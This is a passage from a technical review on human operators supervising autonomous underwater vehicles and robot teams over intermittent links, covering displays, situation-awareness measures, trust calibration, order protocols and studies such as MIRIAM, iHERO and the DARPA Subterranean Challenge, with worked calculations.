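If an error of 5 percentage points in the battery charge would matter, and the AUV might use 5 points an hour more than planned, a battery reading is accurate enough for an hour. If the AUV's speed is off by 10 percent, or 0.15 metres per second, and the operator needs to know its position to within 200 metres, a position report is accurate enough for about 22 minutes. A single age limit for "old data" warnings would therefore be too long for some readings and too short for others. The operator can't calculate a limit like this for sudden faults, and can only judge how likely one is.

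### What a heartbeat leaves out

Ho and colleagues found in their 2011 report for the Canadian military that an AUV might send its operator only a "heartbeat", a signal that it is operating. Even when the AUV also sent its position, the operator had no assurance that it had carried out its task as programmed. Ho and colleagues gave this as the main reason for operators' low trust.

A heartbeat can't provide that assurance. In the dredger example, the AUV's computer, propeller and modem all worked, so it would have sent normal heartbeats while its sonar recorded nothing useful. Ho and colleagues expected better modems to help, but also expected greater autonomy to make awareness harder to maintain, because it takes the operator further from what the vehicle is doing.

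They found little experimental evidence of how serious these problems were and called for a research programme. Researchers have since tested displays, warnings and conversational systems on people. Several of these studies used live pictures or simulated missions, so they provide better evidence of how people use information than of how people cope without it.

### Displays for measured, predicted and unknown information

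For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems about monitoring vehicles and dealing with problems. They concluded that existing displays didn't meet operators' needs and would probably serve future supervisors even less well. They asked about tasks and future automation rather than display preferences because their earlier research had shown that even experts have poor intuitions about displays.

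An example of an appealing but risky display is a vehicle symbol that moves smoothly across a map. If the software calculates its movement from an old report, the operator may take it for a live position. A better display would keep measurements, predictions and gaps visibly separate. For the harbour AUV at 10:30, it would need to distinguish the following:

| Item | Measured by 09:58 | Predicted for 10:30 | Unknown |
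|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Beside the buoy | Between the end of line 5 and 450 m along line 6 | Whether it has left its route |
| Charge | 77% | 68 to 71%, at 11 to 16% an hour | Whether a fault is using more |
| Survey | Lines 1 to 4 complete | Line 5 complete or nearly so | Whether the new sonar data are usable |
| Objects | One, 1.5 m across | No basis for a prediction | Whether the AUV has found another |

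The map could use a solid symbol for the measured position and a hollow one for the prediction, with an outline that grows until the next report. When that report arrives, the software should keep the hollow symbol on the screen briefly. If the AUV is 300 metres from its predicted position, the gap may be the operator's first sign of a strong current or an unplanned detour, and a display that just moved the symbol would hide it.

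In *Exploring Ecological Interface Design for Future ROV Capabilities*, Fay, Roberts and Stanton propose showing a vehicle's remaining range as a circle on the map, so the operator doesn't have to work it out from a fuel figure. They also suggest showing why the vehicle is taking a particular route, for example by highlighting weaker currents. Their proposal is for cabled ROVs, and they haven't tested it with operators.

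A single circle could make an AUV's remaining range look more certain than it is. At 77 percent charge, the harbour AUV has 57 points left above its 20 percent limit. If it uses 11 percent an hour, it could travel another 28 kilometres, but at 16 percent it could travel only 19. The display could draw an inner and an outer circle for these distances, then shrink both as the silence continues and the AUV uses more of its battery.

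### Measuring awareness

Researchers can test a display in several ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they stop a simulation without warning and ask the participant questions such as where the vehicle is and what it will do next. They then compare the answers with the facts. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own understanding, the attention they had available and the attention the situation demanded:

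SART score = understanding + available attention − demand

Researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire, alongside SART, because a display that improves awareness may not be worth having if it exhausts the operator.

SAGAT and SART can give quite different results. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison, which found that SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while SART had more to do with their confidence. The difference is especially important when reports are old. At 10:30, the harbour operator could give high SART ratings because the screen is clear and the plan is familiar, then give a wrong answer to a SAGAT question about the final charge.

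Wang and colleagues' own study used SART and NASA-TLX. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three nearby vehicles or drones moved towards the one they were monitoring. Participants saw four camera views, felt vibrations from a vest that indicated where the hazards were, or had both. They reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, then filled in the questionnaires. Their mean scores were:

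| Vehicle and measure | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, SART | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone, SART | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |
| Car, workload | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| Drone, workload | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

The paper's text gives the car's SART score with both the vest and the cameras as 23.69, but the separate ratings add up to about 25.4, so the figure in the paper's table is probably correct. Across both vehicles, the vest significantly improved SART scores, with or without the cameras, but made no significant difference to workload. The drone was harder to monitor, with 14 possible hazard positions at three heights, compared with eight at one height for the car.

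Wang and colleagues analysed five outcomes, all of them ratings, so the study can't show how much the vest improved participants' accuracy. The vest also signalled each hazard's position directly, which made the task easier than working it out from camera images.

The communication link also makes the results harder to apply to AUVs. Participants received everything live, and the hazards approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, arriving in a little over three seconds. An acoustic warning sent from 15 kilometres away would take ten seconds to reach the operator. A vest needs very little data, since four bits can identify any of 14 positions, but with that delay it would be more useful for drawing attention to a new report than for helping an operator avoid a collision.

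### Status indicators

A vehicle can also summarise its situation before it sends anything. In *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) turn measurements into "semantic indicators", scores from 0 to 1 that represent what the measurements mean for the mission. The indicators cover risks to the robot, radiation, signs of human activity and noise in the laser scanner the robot uses to navigate.

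For laser noise, the score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−5 × (noise − 1)))

A noise level of 0.6 gives a score of 0.12, a level of 1 gives 0.5, and a level of 1.4, at which the robot stopped navigating in the researchers' tests, gives 0.88. The operator doesn't need to know how much laser noise is dangerous, because the formula includes that judgement. But if the researchers chose the wrong numbers for a new environment, the operator would see a reassuring score and no sign of a problem.

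The framework also combines the scores into a single measure of how much is happening around the robot. It multiplies each score by a weight that grows with the score, so one strong warning counts for more than several weak ones. Before final scaling, one score of 0.9 and three of 0.1 give a total of 2.57, while four scores of 0.3 give 1.62. A busy operator could use this measure to decide when to look at a robot, but would still need the separate scores to find out why the measure was high.

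Ruan and colleagues then tested three of the indicators with people in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025). Participants had five minutes to find victims and bring a robot through a mock disaster site while also comparing pairs of three-dimensional shapes. They could let the robot follow its planned route or drive it themselves. Each participant did the task once with the indicators and once without.

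The analysis covered 14 of the 16 people recruited. With the indicators, participants reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX, switched between driving and autonomy faster when something changed, and trusted their own awareness of the situation more. They did not find significantly more victims or reach the end point significantly more often.

Two choices in the analysis weaken these results. First, the researchers compared 12 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, which they considered acceptable in an exploratory study. If the measures were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one apparently significant result. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and the lowest was 0.007. Second, they excluded a participant who had "zero trust in any robot system" and never used the autonomous mode, although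 such a person might be among those who most need a trust-building display.

The indicators suit a poor link because they are short. Three scores with two decimal places would fit into 21 bits. But participants also had a live camera view, so they could check a score against what they saw. An AUV operator would often have only the score. Greater trust in one's awareness helps only if the awareness is accurate, and the study didn't test participants' knowledge with SAGAT questions.

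### Asking about the mission in ordinary language

Heriot-Watt University and the Edinburgh company SeeByte built MIRIAM, a chat system for AUV operators. According to *MIRIAM* (2018), operators can ask it about a vehicle's plan, objectives, past activities and progress, and it sends messages about important events, such as faults, unprompted. It works alongside SeeTrack, SeeByte's map display, which shows the vehicles' predicted paths.

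*A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIRIAM answers an operator's questions. MIRIAM regularly collects mission data from SeeByte's autonomy software and stores them in a database. When the operator types or speaks a question, MIRIAM works out the meaning, searches the database and writes a reply. Fault warnings stay pinned to the screen while the rest of the conversation scrolls away.

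Because MIRIAM searches its own database, it can answer immediately even when the AUV is out of contact. But its answer can be no newer than the latest report, and a fluent sentence in the present tense can make old information seem current. If the harbour operator asks at 10:30 where the AUV is, a good reply would be "It was beside the buoy at 09:58 and should now be on line 6." This reply separates the measurement from the prediction, as the map should.

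MIRIAM can also explain why a vehicle did something, or why it didn't do something else. Its explanations are based on those of an expert who watched videos of missions and described the reasons for the vehicles' behaviour. This works even with software whose decisions are difficult to inspect. However, the expert was interpreting the behaviour, so a plausible explanation could still be wrong about why the software acted. An AUV's own record of which instruction it followed would be better evidence, and could take only a few bits to send.

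In the main user study, *Keep Me in the Loop* by Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, experienced operators monitoring simulated AUV missions had better situation awareness with MIRIAM and the map display than with the map alone. Their task was closer to an AUV crew's work than those in the car, drone and disaster-site experiments, but the simulator used to develop MIRIAM treated AUVs as if they were always on Wi-Fi. With half-hour-old data, the benefit could be larger because operators would have more questions, or smaller because the database would contain less information to answer them.

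Robb and Scharff Willners's team then took MIRIAM to a Scottish sea loch for its first test with a real vehicle. An AUV sent acoustic messages to a small robot boat, which relayed them by Wi-Fi to a control room ashore. After six days of trials spread over about six weeks, an operator could monitor a survey and ask about it while it was under way. The trial also exposed a flaw in the simulation, as MIRIAM's software for finding vehicles had to be changed to cope with one that was only sometimes in contact. Differences in message format also affected how MIRIAM handled the AUV's position.

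The acoustic modems could send data up to 3.5 kilometres at up to 13,900 bits per second, more than 40 times the rate of a typical long-range link. Offshore Technology, a trade publication, reports that trials in Loch Linnhe increased situational awareness and trust, but gives no figures for either. Robb and colleagues describe their trial as a demonstration of the system and report no measurements of the operators' awareness.

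### Trust without watching

People typically trust distant robots less than ones beside them, according to earlier studies cited in *Explain Yourself* (2018), another paper on conversational reports. Someone working beside a robot can watch it avoid obstacles all day, while an AUV operator has to judge the vehicle from tests before launch, a few reports during the dive and the data afterwards. Kaeli's idea of letting operators teach the vehicle what its data means to them may help build trust, but this also depends on the communications link.

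Trust is well calibrated when it matches the vehicle's reliability at a particular task. According to Ho and colleagues, people with too little trust supervise automation more closely, which increases their workload, or stop using it, while those with too much become complacent, make biased decisions and lose awareness. On a poor link, an operator often can't supervise more closely, so distrust may lead to a needless recall or search. An operator who trusts the vehicle too much may take its silence as a sign of success.

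Suppose the harbour AUV should be at the buoy for its ten-minute contact and send a heartbeat every minute. If it is healthy, each heartbeat has a 30 percent chance of getting lost. If it has failed, it sends nothing. Let f be the operator's estimate, before the contact, of the chance that it has failed. After n missing heartbeats:

chance of failure = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × 0.3ⁿ)

Suppose too that a search for a healthy AUV wastes two hours, while leaving a failed one to drift costs ten. A search is then worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds one in six. Three operators with different levels of trust would behave as follows:

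| Estimated chance of failure before contact | After 1 missing heartbeat | After 3 | After 5 | Starts a search after | Chance of a needless search over six contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 80% | 98% | 1 missing | 88% |
| 1% | 3% | 27% | 81% | 3 missing | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4% | 29% | 5 missing | 1% |

The last column applies when the AUV stays healthy but the first heartbeats of a contact do not arrive. If the real chance of failure is 1 percent, the distrustful operator will probably waste two hours during the survey. The overtrusting operator starts a necessary search only two minutes late, because the AUV missed a scheduled contact.

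Overtrust can do much more damage when nobody expects to hear from the vehicle. Between scheduled contacts, a healthy AUV and a failed one are equally silent, so silence is not evidence of either. An operator who takes it as a sign of success has no reason to prepare for a search or check whether the survey data will be usable. If the AUV has no scheduled contacts, that mistake can last until the end of the dive.

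The calculation also assumes that heartbeats go missing independently, but a shadow zone can block all of them, so the operator needs to know how the link fails as well as how the vehicle fails. If there is a 10 percent chance that the water blocks the whole contact, an operator who started with a 1 percent estimate of failure should raise it to only about 9 percent after ten missing heartbeats. Listening from another place would then be better than starting a search.

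False alarms create a different problem for calibrating trust. Ho and colleagues report that sonar operators considered mine-detection software more of a burden than a help because it raised so many false alarms. Suppose such software checks 1,000 objects, ten of which are mines. If it flags nine of the mines and 5 percent of the harmless objects, about 50 of its 59 alarms are false. The operator is right to doubt any one alarm, but the software has reduced the number of objects to inspect from 1,000 to 59. It has also missed a mine, so trusting it to clear an area would be a mistake.

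### Learning from finished dives

After a dive, the crew can use the AUV's full log to see what they missed and compare the vehicle's real position, charge and behaviour with what the operator believed between reports. MIRIAM grew out of REGIME, a system that reported on missions after they finished.

The crew can also test whether operators trust the predicted position too much or too little. If the display draws an area that should contain the AUV 90 percent of the time, about nine in ten of its logged positions should fall inside. If only six in ten do, the area is too small and operators are trusting the prediction too much. If every position falls well inside, the area is probably too large and may cause needless concern. The crew should check long silences separately, because good predictions after two minutes can make the overall results look good even when predictions after 40 minutes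 are bad.

A run of successful dives is weaker evidence than it feels. After n dives without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is:

highest likely failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 14 percent after 20 dives and 3 percent after 100. It assumes that the dives are similar, so a record from open water is weak evidence about work under ice, and new software may make old successes less relevant. The crew also has to define success by the data, because counting every AUV that came back as a success would have included the dredger survey.

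Instructors can use the same logs for training. They can replay a dive with only the reports the operator received, pause it during a silence, ask trainees SAGAT questions about the vehicle's position and battery, and check the answers against the log. Trainees should see ordinary dives as well as failures, or they may learn to treat every missing report as an emergency.

### Human error and lost vehicles

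It is hard to measure how often poor awareness or misplaced trust leads to the loss of an AUV. Ho and colleagues wrote that the role of human factors in such accidents was unknown. They cite a 2010 estimate by Meng and Qingyu that attributes 52 percent of losses to manufacturing errors, 25 percent to maintenance, 14 percent to design, 7 percent to operations and 2 percent to external factors. The operations figure may understate the role of people, because people also build, maintain and design the vehicles, and an operator may miss the early signs of a manufacturing fault.

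Loh, Brito and colleagues observe in *Human Error in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Deployment* that earlier risk analyses mostly dealt with technical problems and fixed chains of cause and effect. They use system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that grow, shrink and affect one another over time. One such quantity is a crew's experience, which grows with dives and shrinks when people leave. A less experienced crew may make more mistakes, lose a vehicle and then have fewer dives to learn from.

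*A hybrid fuzzy system dynamics approach for risk analysis of AUV operations*, by the same group, presents a related model that adds fuzzy sets, which let a team count as partly experienced. In the model, the team's initial experience affected the risk of losing the AUV, and losing experienced people late in a programme had a greater effect than losing them early. This may be because the team has less time to rebuild its experience before the remaining dives.

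These results come from a model, so they depend on how Loh and colleagues represented experience and its effects. They still suggest that, as a precaution, the people in an AUV programme who know the vehicle's normal silences and faults should record them and train their replacements before leaving.

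## Human intervention during brief contact

When the harbour AUV reaches its buoy after 50 minutes without contact, the operator has 10 minutes to find out what has happened and, if necessary, change the mission. The AUV then leaves with whatever orders it has.

### Ten minutes at the buoy

Suppose the dredger has spoiled lines 7 and 8 again, but this time the AUV measures how much of each line has usable depth readings. Its modem delivers 300 bits per second, and the buoy is so close that the sound's travel time hardly matters. The contact could go like this:

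| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:50 | The AUV reports 56 percent charge and lines 7 and 8 complete, with only 4 percent of their depth readings usable |
| 11:51 | The operator checks the earlier reports and finds that lines 5 and 6 were normal |
| 11:52 | The operator requests a 12,000-bit sonar thumbnail, which takes 40 seconds to send |
| 11:53 | The thumbnail shows a dense cloud in the water, so the sonar itself is probably working, and the operator phones the port office |
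| 11:57 | The port office says the dredger will stop at 13:30, and the operator orders the AUV to repeat both lines at the end of the survey |
| 11:58 | The AUV replies with its new plan, which ends at 14:50 with 23 percent charge |
| 11:59 | The operator compares the reply with the intended change and approves it |
| 12:00 | The AUV leaves for line 9 |

The messages took less than a minute in total and the phone call took four minutes, so a faster modem would have saved very little time. Preparation would have saved more, because the AUV could have sent the thumbnail unprompted when a line failed its test, and the operator could have drafted an order for repeating lines before the contact began.

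The operator also needs a cut-off time for new orders. An order sent at 11:59 may well arrive, but the operator will have no time to read the AUV's reply and correct a mistake. Unless the vehicle is in danger, letting it leave with its old orders is usually safer, and the operator can spend the next hour preparing a better change.

### Knowing whether an order arrived

A receipt from the modem shows only that the message arrived. The AUV may still reject the order because it conflicts with a limit, or accept it and fail to carry it out an hour later. The operator therefore needs separate replies for receipt, acceptance and completion. The most useful reply restates the new plan, because the operator can then catch mistakes in the order itself, even if the AUV received it correctly.

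Replies can get lost too. Suppose each message independently has a 30 percent chance of being lost. When the operator sends an order, there is a 30 percent chance that it won't arrive, and a 21 percent chance that it will arrive but the reply will be lost. If the operator hears nothing, the AUV therefore has the order in 21 of every 51 cases, or 41 percent. After three unanswered attempts to send the same order, the chance that the AUV has it is 80 percent. An operator who takes the silence as a failure and sends a different order may leave the AUV trying to follow both.

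Each order should therefore carry a number. If the AUV receives order 14 three times, it carries out the order once and repeats its reply. Without the number, it might survey lines 7 and 8 three times.

### Orders based on an old picture

An operator's order can be out of date by the time the vehicle receives it. Suppose an AUV 15 kilometres from its ship reports an interesting object to its left, and the operator reads the report 12 minutes after the measurement. By then the AUV has travelled another 1,080 metres. If the operator orders it to turn left and search, it will search the wrong part of the seabed. An order to search within 100 metres of the object's coordinates would still work if the AUV's estimate of its own position is accurate enough.

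Coordinates don't help if the vehicle's plan or condition has changed. In the earlier example of the strong tide, the harbour AUV dropped lines 11 and 12 to save its battery. If an operator who hasn't heard about this tells it to repeat two lines after line 12, the AUV will never reach the point where the order applies. If the operator instead sends a complete new plan with all twelve lines, it will restore the two lines that the AUV lacks the battery power to run.

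Relays add another danger, because a buoy or a second vehicle may store an order and deliver it much later. An order to wait while a ferry passes could arrive an hour late and stop the AUV in the path of the next ferry.

The operator can guard against these mistakes with an expiry time, after which the AUV discards the order, and with preconditions, which the AUV checks against its own current measurements. For the order sent at 11:57, they could look like this:

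| Part of the order | Content | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 14 | Carrying out a repeated message twice |
| Plan to change | Version 3 | Overwriting a change the operator hasn't heard about |
| Action | Repeat lines 7 and 8 after the last remaining line | Waiting for a line the AUV has dropped |
| Precondition | Forecast charge at the end is at least 20 percent | Breaking the battery limit |
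| Expiry | Start by 14:10 or discard | Missing the 15:00 pick-up |
| If rejected | Keep the present plan and report the reason | Leaving the operator to guess |

The number and the plan version can each take eight bits, the charge can take seven, and a time to the nearest minute can take eleven. These 34 bits take about a tenth of a second to send. The AUV's clock must also agree with the operator's, or the AUV will apply the expiry time too early or too late.

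An overly strict precondition can do harm. If the operator required the AUV to be within 50 metres of its predicted position, a slight current could make the AUV reject a good order, and the next chance to send one might be an hour away. The precondition should test only for something that would make the action harmful or pointless.

### Arranging the next contact

The harbour AUV already spends a sixth of its working time at the buoy. More frequent contacts would give the operator more recent information and more chances to intervene, but leave less time for the survey. A team has more options because one vehicle can carry another's data while the rest continue working.

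*iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots that explore a building or cave where radio works only at close range. The operator sets a time limit, T, within which anything a robot maps must reach the operator. T is effectively a maximum age of information for the map.

Each robot has two regular partners, as if the team stood in a ring. When two partners meet, they merge their maps, exchange plans and arrange their next meeting as follows:

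1. They find the time up to which the operator is certain to have every robot's map, counting deliveries that are already scheduled. Adding T gives the deadline for the next delivery.
2. They work out the earliest meeting they could manage if they did no more exploring in between. If a robot that left this meeting for the operator would miss the deadline, one of the two must visit the operator before they meet.
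3. They plan a route through nearby places at the edge of the known map and choose a meeting point along it.
4. If that meeting would be too late, they remove the place that costs the most travel time and plan again.

The final meeting has to satisfy this condition:

meeting time + travel time to the operator ≤ time up to which the operator has every map + T

Suppose T is 120 seconds and the operator is certain to have every robot's map up to the 60th second of the mission. The next delivery is due by the 180th second. Two robots plan a route on which they would meet at 150 seconds, 40 seconds' drive from the operator. A delivery from there would arrive at 190 seconds, so they drop one place from the route. This brings the meeting forward to 135 seconds and the delivery to 175.

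The ring lets a single returning robot report on the whole team, because each robot passes on what it learned at earlier meetings. The guarantee depends on the robots predicting their travel times reasonably well. If a robot breaks down, its partner waits at the meeting point for a set time, then arranges a smaller ring. Information may reach the operator slightly late until the team recovers.

### What frequent updates cost

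A time limit also limits how far the robots can go. Tian and colleagues show that, if the operator stays still, the known map can't extend further than:

greatest distance = (1 − 1/2ᴺ) × T × speed + N × radio range

A single robot has to turn back after half its time, so at 0.5 metres per second with a 120-second limit, it can reach 30 metres plus its radio range. Six robots that pass their maps along can reach 59 metres plus six radio ranges, or about 80 metres if each range is 3.5 metres. Doubling the time limit would raise that to about 139 metres.

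The researchers simulated six such robots in an office of 50 by 30 metres, with the operator in one corner:

| Result | 120-second limit | 240-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest age of map data | 118 s | 227 s |
| Office mapped | 53% | 100% |
| Robots returned at | 87, 173, 207, 275, 361 and 431 s | 232, 432, 588 and 762 s |
| New area delivered each time | 15, 19, 0, 6, 2 and 4% | 45, 15, 15 and 18% |

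With the shorter limit, the robots soon spent most of their time travelling and meeting, and the operator's regular updates contained almost nothing new. With the longer limit, the operator received the whole map but heard nothing for the first 232 seconds, so a robot in trouble near the start might have waited almost four minutes for help.

The operator can also move into the area that the robots have explored. In a simulated cave with five robots and a 100-second limit, the team mapped 59 percent of the cave when the operator stayed still and all of it when the operator moved. With two people who chose their own positions, the team finished in 512 and 481 seconds. With randomly chosen positions, it finished in 490 seconds, but the operator moved six times instead of three. The software allowed only positions that kept the robots' scheduled meetings within reach, and these usually lay towards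 the unexplored area, so the person's judgement in choosing among them made little difference to the finishing time.

The comparison with other methods is uneven because the operator moved only under iHERO. With four robots and a 150-second limit, iHERO mapped three simulated environments completely, while the alternatives mapped 62 to 86 percent. When the operator stayed still, iHERO mapped 70 to 92 percent, and in the smaller office a method that divided the robots into subgroups mapped more, 85 percent against 77. Meetings did save a lot of travel. Robots that explored independently returned to the operator 16 times per mission, while iHERO's returned about five times.

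The team also tested four real robots in a 25-by-20-metre office. The map data the operator received was never more than 102 seconds old, within the 120-second limit. The operator asked the robots to give one room priority and moved down the corridor once, and the robots finished the map in 484 seconds. The test shows that the system can work, but not how well other operators would use it, because it involved only one operator, a robotics expert, in one building.

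### Building a live link when someone needs it

An operator needs a minute or two of continuous video to open a door by remote control. *MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the meetings and time limit of iHERO but also lets some of the robots leave the ring and form a chain of radio relays.

A robot can't leave the ring without warning, because its partners would wait for it. Suppose A, B and C are neighbours in the ring and B has to leave. When A and B meet, A plans a new meeting with C. B passes the details to C at their next meeting and then leaves. To rejoin, B waits beside the operator until another robot arrives, and the two arrange a place for B in the ring.

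Software then picks positions along the path from the operator to the task, close enough together for a good signal, and assigns robots to them so that the last one arrives as early as possible. The operator can steer the robot at the far end while the remaining robots keep exploring. Robots can also request such a link when they need help.

In a simulated office of 90 by 70 metres, two operators and eight robots completed five such tasks while they mapped the building. One robot needed 25 seconds to open a door under remote control, but the task occupied three of that operator's four robots for 60 seconds, including the time to get into position. The five tasks took about 20 minutes of robot time, not counting the return to the ring. That is 6 to 7 percent of the eight robots' combined time before both operators received complete maps, which seems a small share for jobs the robots couldn't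 do alone.

Tian and colleagues also compared MoRoCo with a version that had no operator input during the mission. Each team had four robots, and the limit was 160 seconds:

| Environment | With operator input | Without operator input |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 60 × 50 m | 100% | 75.6% |
| Cave, 65 × 57 m | 100% | 80.5% |
| Indoor site, 120 × 90 m | 100% | 33.2% |

Again, much of this difference probably comes from the operator's movement. In another test, in a large underground environment, a team of eight robots mapped only 32.6 percent of the area when it couldn't move its operator to a distant new position. When the whole team could make that move together, it finished the map.

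The hardware test used two operators, each with two robots, in an office of 100 by 30 metres. Map data reached the operators within 287 seconds, under the limit of 300. One operator pushed open a door by remote control, and the other used a robot arm to pick up and move a bottle, which took four minutes. As with iHERO, the evaluation measured the robots' coverage and timing, but not what the operators understood or whether the updates led to better decisions.

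Neither method transfers directly to AUVs. Two underwater vehicles could meet to exchange data over a short, fast link, but currents make their arrival times less predictable, and the vehicles may be unable to wait in one place.

### One supervisor and a team underground

Operators in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge had a strong incentive to choose their interventions carefully. Five people could prepare each team's robots at the entrance, but in the final only one supervisor could direct the robots and see their data during a run. The robots also often travelled beyond radio range.

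For the 60-minute final prize run, the organisers hid 40 objects and allowed each team only 45 reports. A report scored if it named the right type of object and gave its position to within five metres. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) describe in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* how these rules required the supervisor of Team CSIRO Data61 to review detections as well as command the robots. The robots had to produce many false alarms to avoid missing objects in unfamiliar surroundings, so the supervisor checked every detection before reporting it.

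Team CSIRO Data61's robots drove back towards the base to deliver their data when necessary. If two met on the way, one could deliver the data from both. The robots could drop small radios to extend the network, but the supervisor had to order this because the software couldn't determine where to place them. Team MARBLE planned to send its agile four-legged robots ahead to explore, followed by wheeled robots that carried six radios each.

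The CSIRO team found that "directed autonomy" was the most effective way to influence the robots. The supervisor marked a region as important, and the robots divided the work by bidding for tasks based on their position and equipment. This suits a poor link because the order is still useful if it takes a few minutes to reach a robot. The team tied for the highest score in the final and placed second on a tiebreak based on the time of its last successful detection.

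Team MARBLE's supervisor could send a robot to a chosen destination or drive it directly. Biggie and colleagues report that their robots completed the 60-minute prize run autonomously except for five interventions, in all of which the supervisor drove a robot directly. Direct driving needs a working connection, so these interventions are evidence of how a person can help while a link is up. A single prize run can't show how many points the supervisor's driving earned.

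The team's display also helped the supervisor decide when to leave a robot alone. It showed the activity, destination and planned path of each robot within radio range. A supervisor who can see that a robot is already heading for an unexplored passage doesn't need to send it there.

Another team, from JPL, gave its supervisor a software assistant called Copilot, which uses automated planning and works with an interface inspired by computer games (Kaufmann, 2022). The team used Copilot in both preliminary missions of the final and in the prize run.

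### Missions with and without an operator's orders

Robinson's group, from Monash University and the Australian research agency CSIRO, then examined how much a supervisor's orders contributed. Their study covers 16 missions and ten hours of robot operation. Four of the missions, which had no comparison, were hour-long runs that Team CSIRO Data61 had already carried out in natural caves. In those four hours, the operator drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes. Of the 16 objects found, the operator identified two by inspecting the map. These results suggested that the robots might manage without orders.

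The other 12 missions, of 30 minutes each, tested this at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. In six of them, the operator could drive the robots, set waypoints or change their priorities. In the other six, the operator started the robots and then left them to explore, even if they got stuck. Safety observers walked behind the robots and could stop them before they damaged something. An operator still reviewed the detections in both conditions, so "robots alone" in the table means that nobody directed their exploration:

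| Result | With operator's orders | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance driven | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The operators' teams found 11.1 percent more objects than the robots alone, covered 11.2 percent more ground and drove 13.6 percent further. They also went longer between safety-related events. Robinson and colleagues give the difference in objects found as 10.52 percent, apparently calculated from the average of the two scores.

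The operators drove robots by hand for an average of only about two minutes per mission, and the robots worked in directed autonomy for 70 percent of the mission time. Even so, the operators reported significantly more effort, mental demand and time pressure than when they only reviewed detections.

### How certain the difference is

Objects in the same mission aren't independent tests, because one blocked passage can hide several of them. Comparing whole missions is therefore safer, though there were only six pairs of missions. If each object were treated as independent, the difference of 9.4 percentage points would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 18 points.

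In two of those pairs, both teams scored the same number of objects, 15 in one and 16 in the other. Even if the operator's team had won all four remaining pairs, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. The study therefore can't establish that an operator's orders generally increase the score. In one autonomous run, the team classified two more objects after the 30 minutes ended, so they weren't counted. Including them would reduce the difference from nine objects to seven.

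Much of the difference in ground covered seems to come from a single obstacle that left a narrow gap. The robots couldn't easily get past it in one autonomous mission, but the operator got them through in the matching mission. On other courses, the robots covered similar areas by the end with or without an operator. The average difference of about 11 percent is a poor guide to any one mission, because an operator may contribute almost nothing for several missions and then make a large difference in the next.

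The order of the missions may explain some of the slower responses. Each operator directed a team through a course, then watched the robots explore the same course on their own. By then the operator had already seen the objects, which could have made the detections quicker to recognise. With no robots to direct, the operators also had more time to read reports. Robinson's team points out that nobody had asked the operators to review detections as fast as possible.

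The only two operators were experts who had each taken part in about 100 runs, so people with less practice might help less or cause more trouble. Most importantly for a poor link, the researchers placed radios along the course in advance to give reasonable communications throughout, so the operators could usually respond when something went wrong. If contact had been limited to ten minutes an hour, the robots at the narrow gap might have been stuck for most of that hour before anyone knew.

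### Which interventions are worth the interruption

Interrupting the robots at the narrow gap risked little because they were making no progress. Intervening is much harder to justify when a vehicle is working normally. Earlier research that Robinson and colleagues cite found that operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

A change of priorities can be valuable when the operator knows something the vehicle can't find out. iHERO's simulations give an idea of what such an order achieves. Two operators each directed three robots in the same office, and each gave priority to a different region:

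| Region | Finished when given priority | Finished otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 341 s | 502 s |
| Top left | 268 s | 521 s |

Each order led the team to search its region several minutes earlier, but the team finished both regions at almost the same time either way. The earlier search would matter a great deal if the operator had reason to expect a survivor there, but an order based on a guess would change little except the sequence.

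Orders also take time to spread. The first operator gave the order when a robot returned after 134 seconds, and the last robot received it 73 seconds later. A request to search a region would still be useful after that delay, but an instruction to turn at the next junction would probably arrive after the robot had passed it. During a brief contact, the operator should therefore favour orders that will still make sense later, and drive a vehicle by hand only if the link is likely to last until the manoeuvre is finished.

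The operator also has to read reports and give orders in the same few minutes. In the Brisbane missions, an object took about 1 minute 45 seconds longer to go from detection to score when the operator was also directing robots. In a ten-minute contact, a delay that long could cause the operator to miss an important alarm.

Often the best response is to let the vehicle continue. If the harbour AUV's report shows good data, enough charge and no unexplained objects, the operator can release it after one minute instead of ten. Doing this at all five contacts between survey lines would save 45 minutes, almost enough to survey two more lines, provided that the timetable shifts earlier to match.

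## Supervising several vehicles at once

An operator who can release a healthy AUV after one minute has most of the hour free, and might be able to supervise more than one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were.

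### Fan-out

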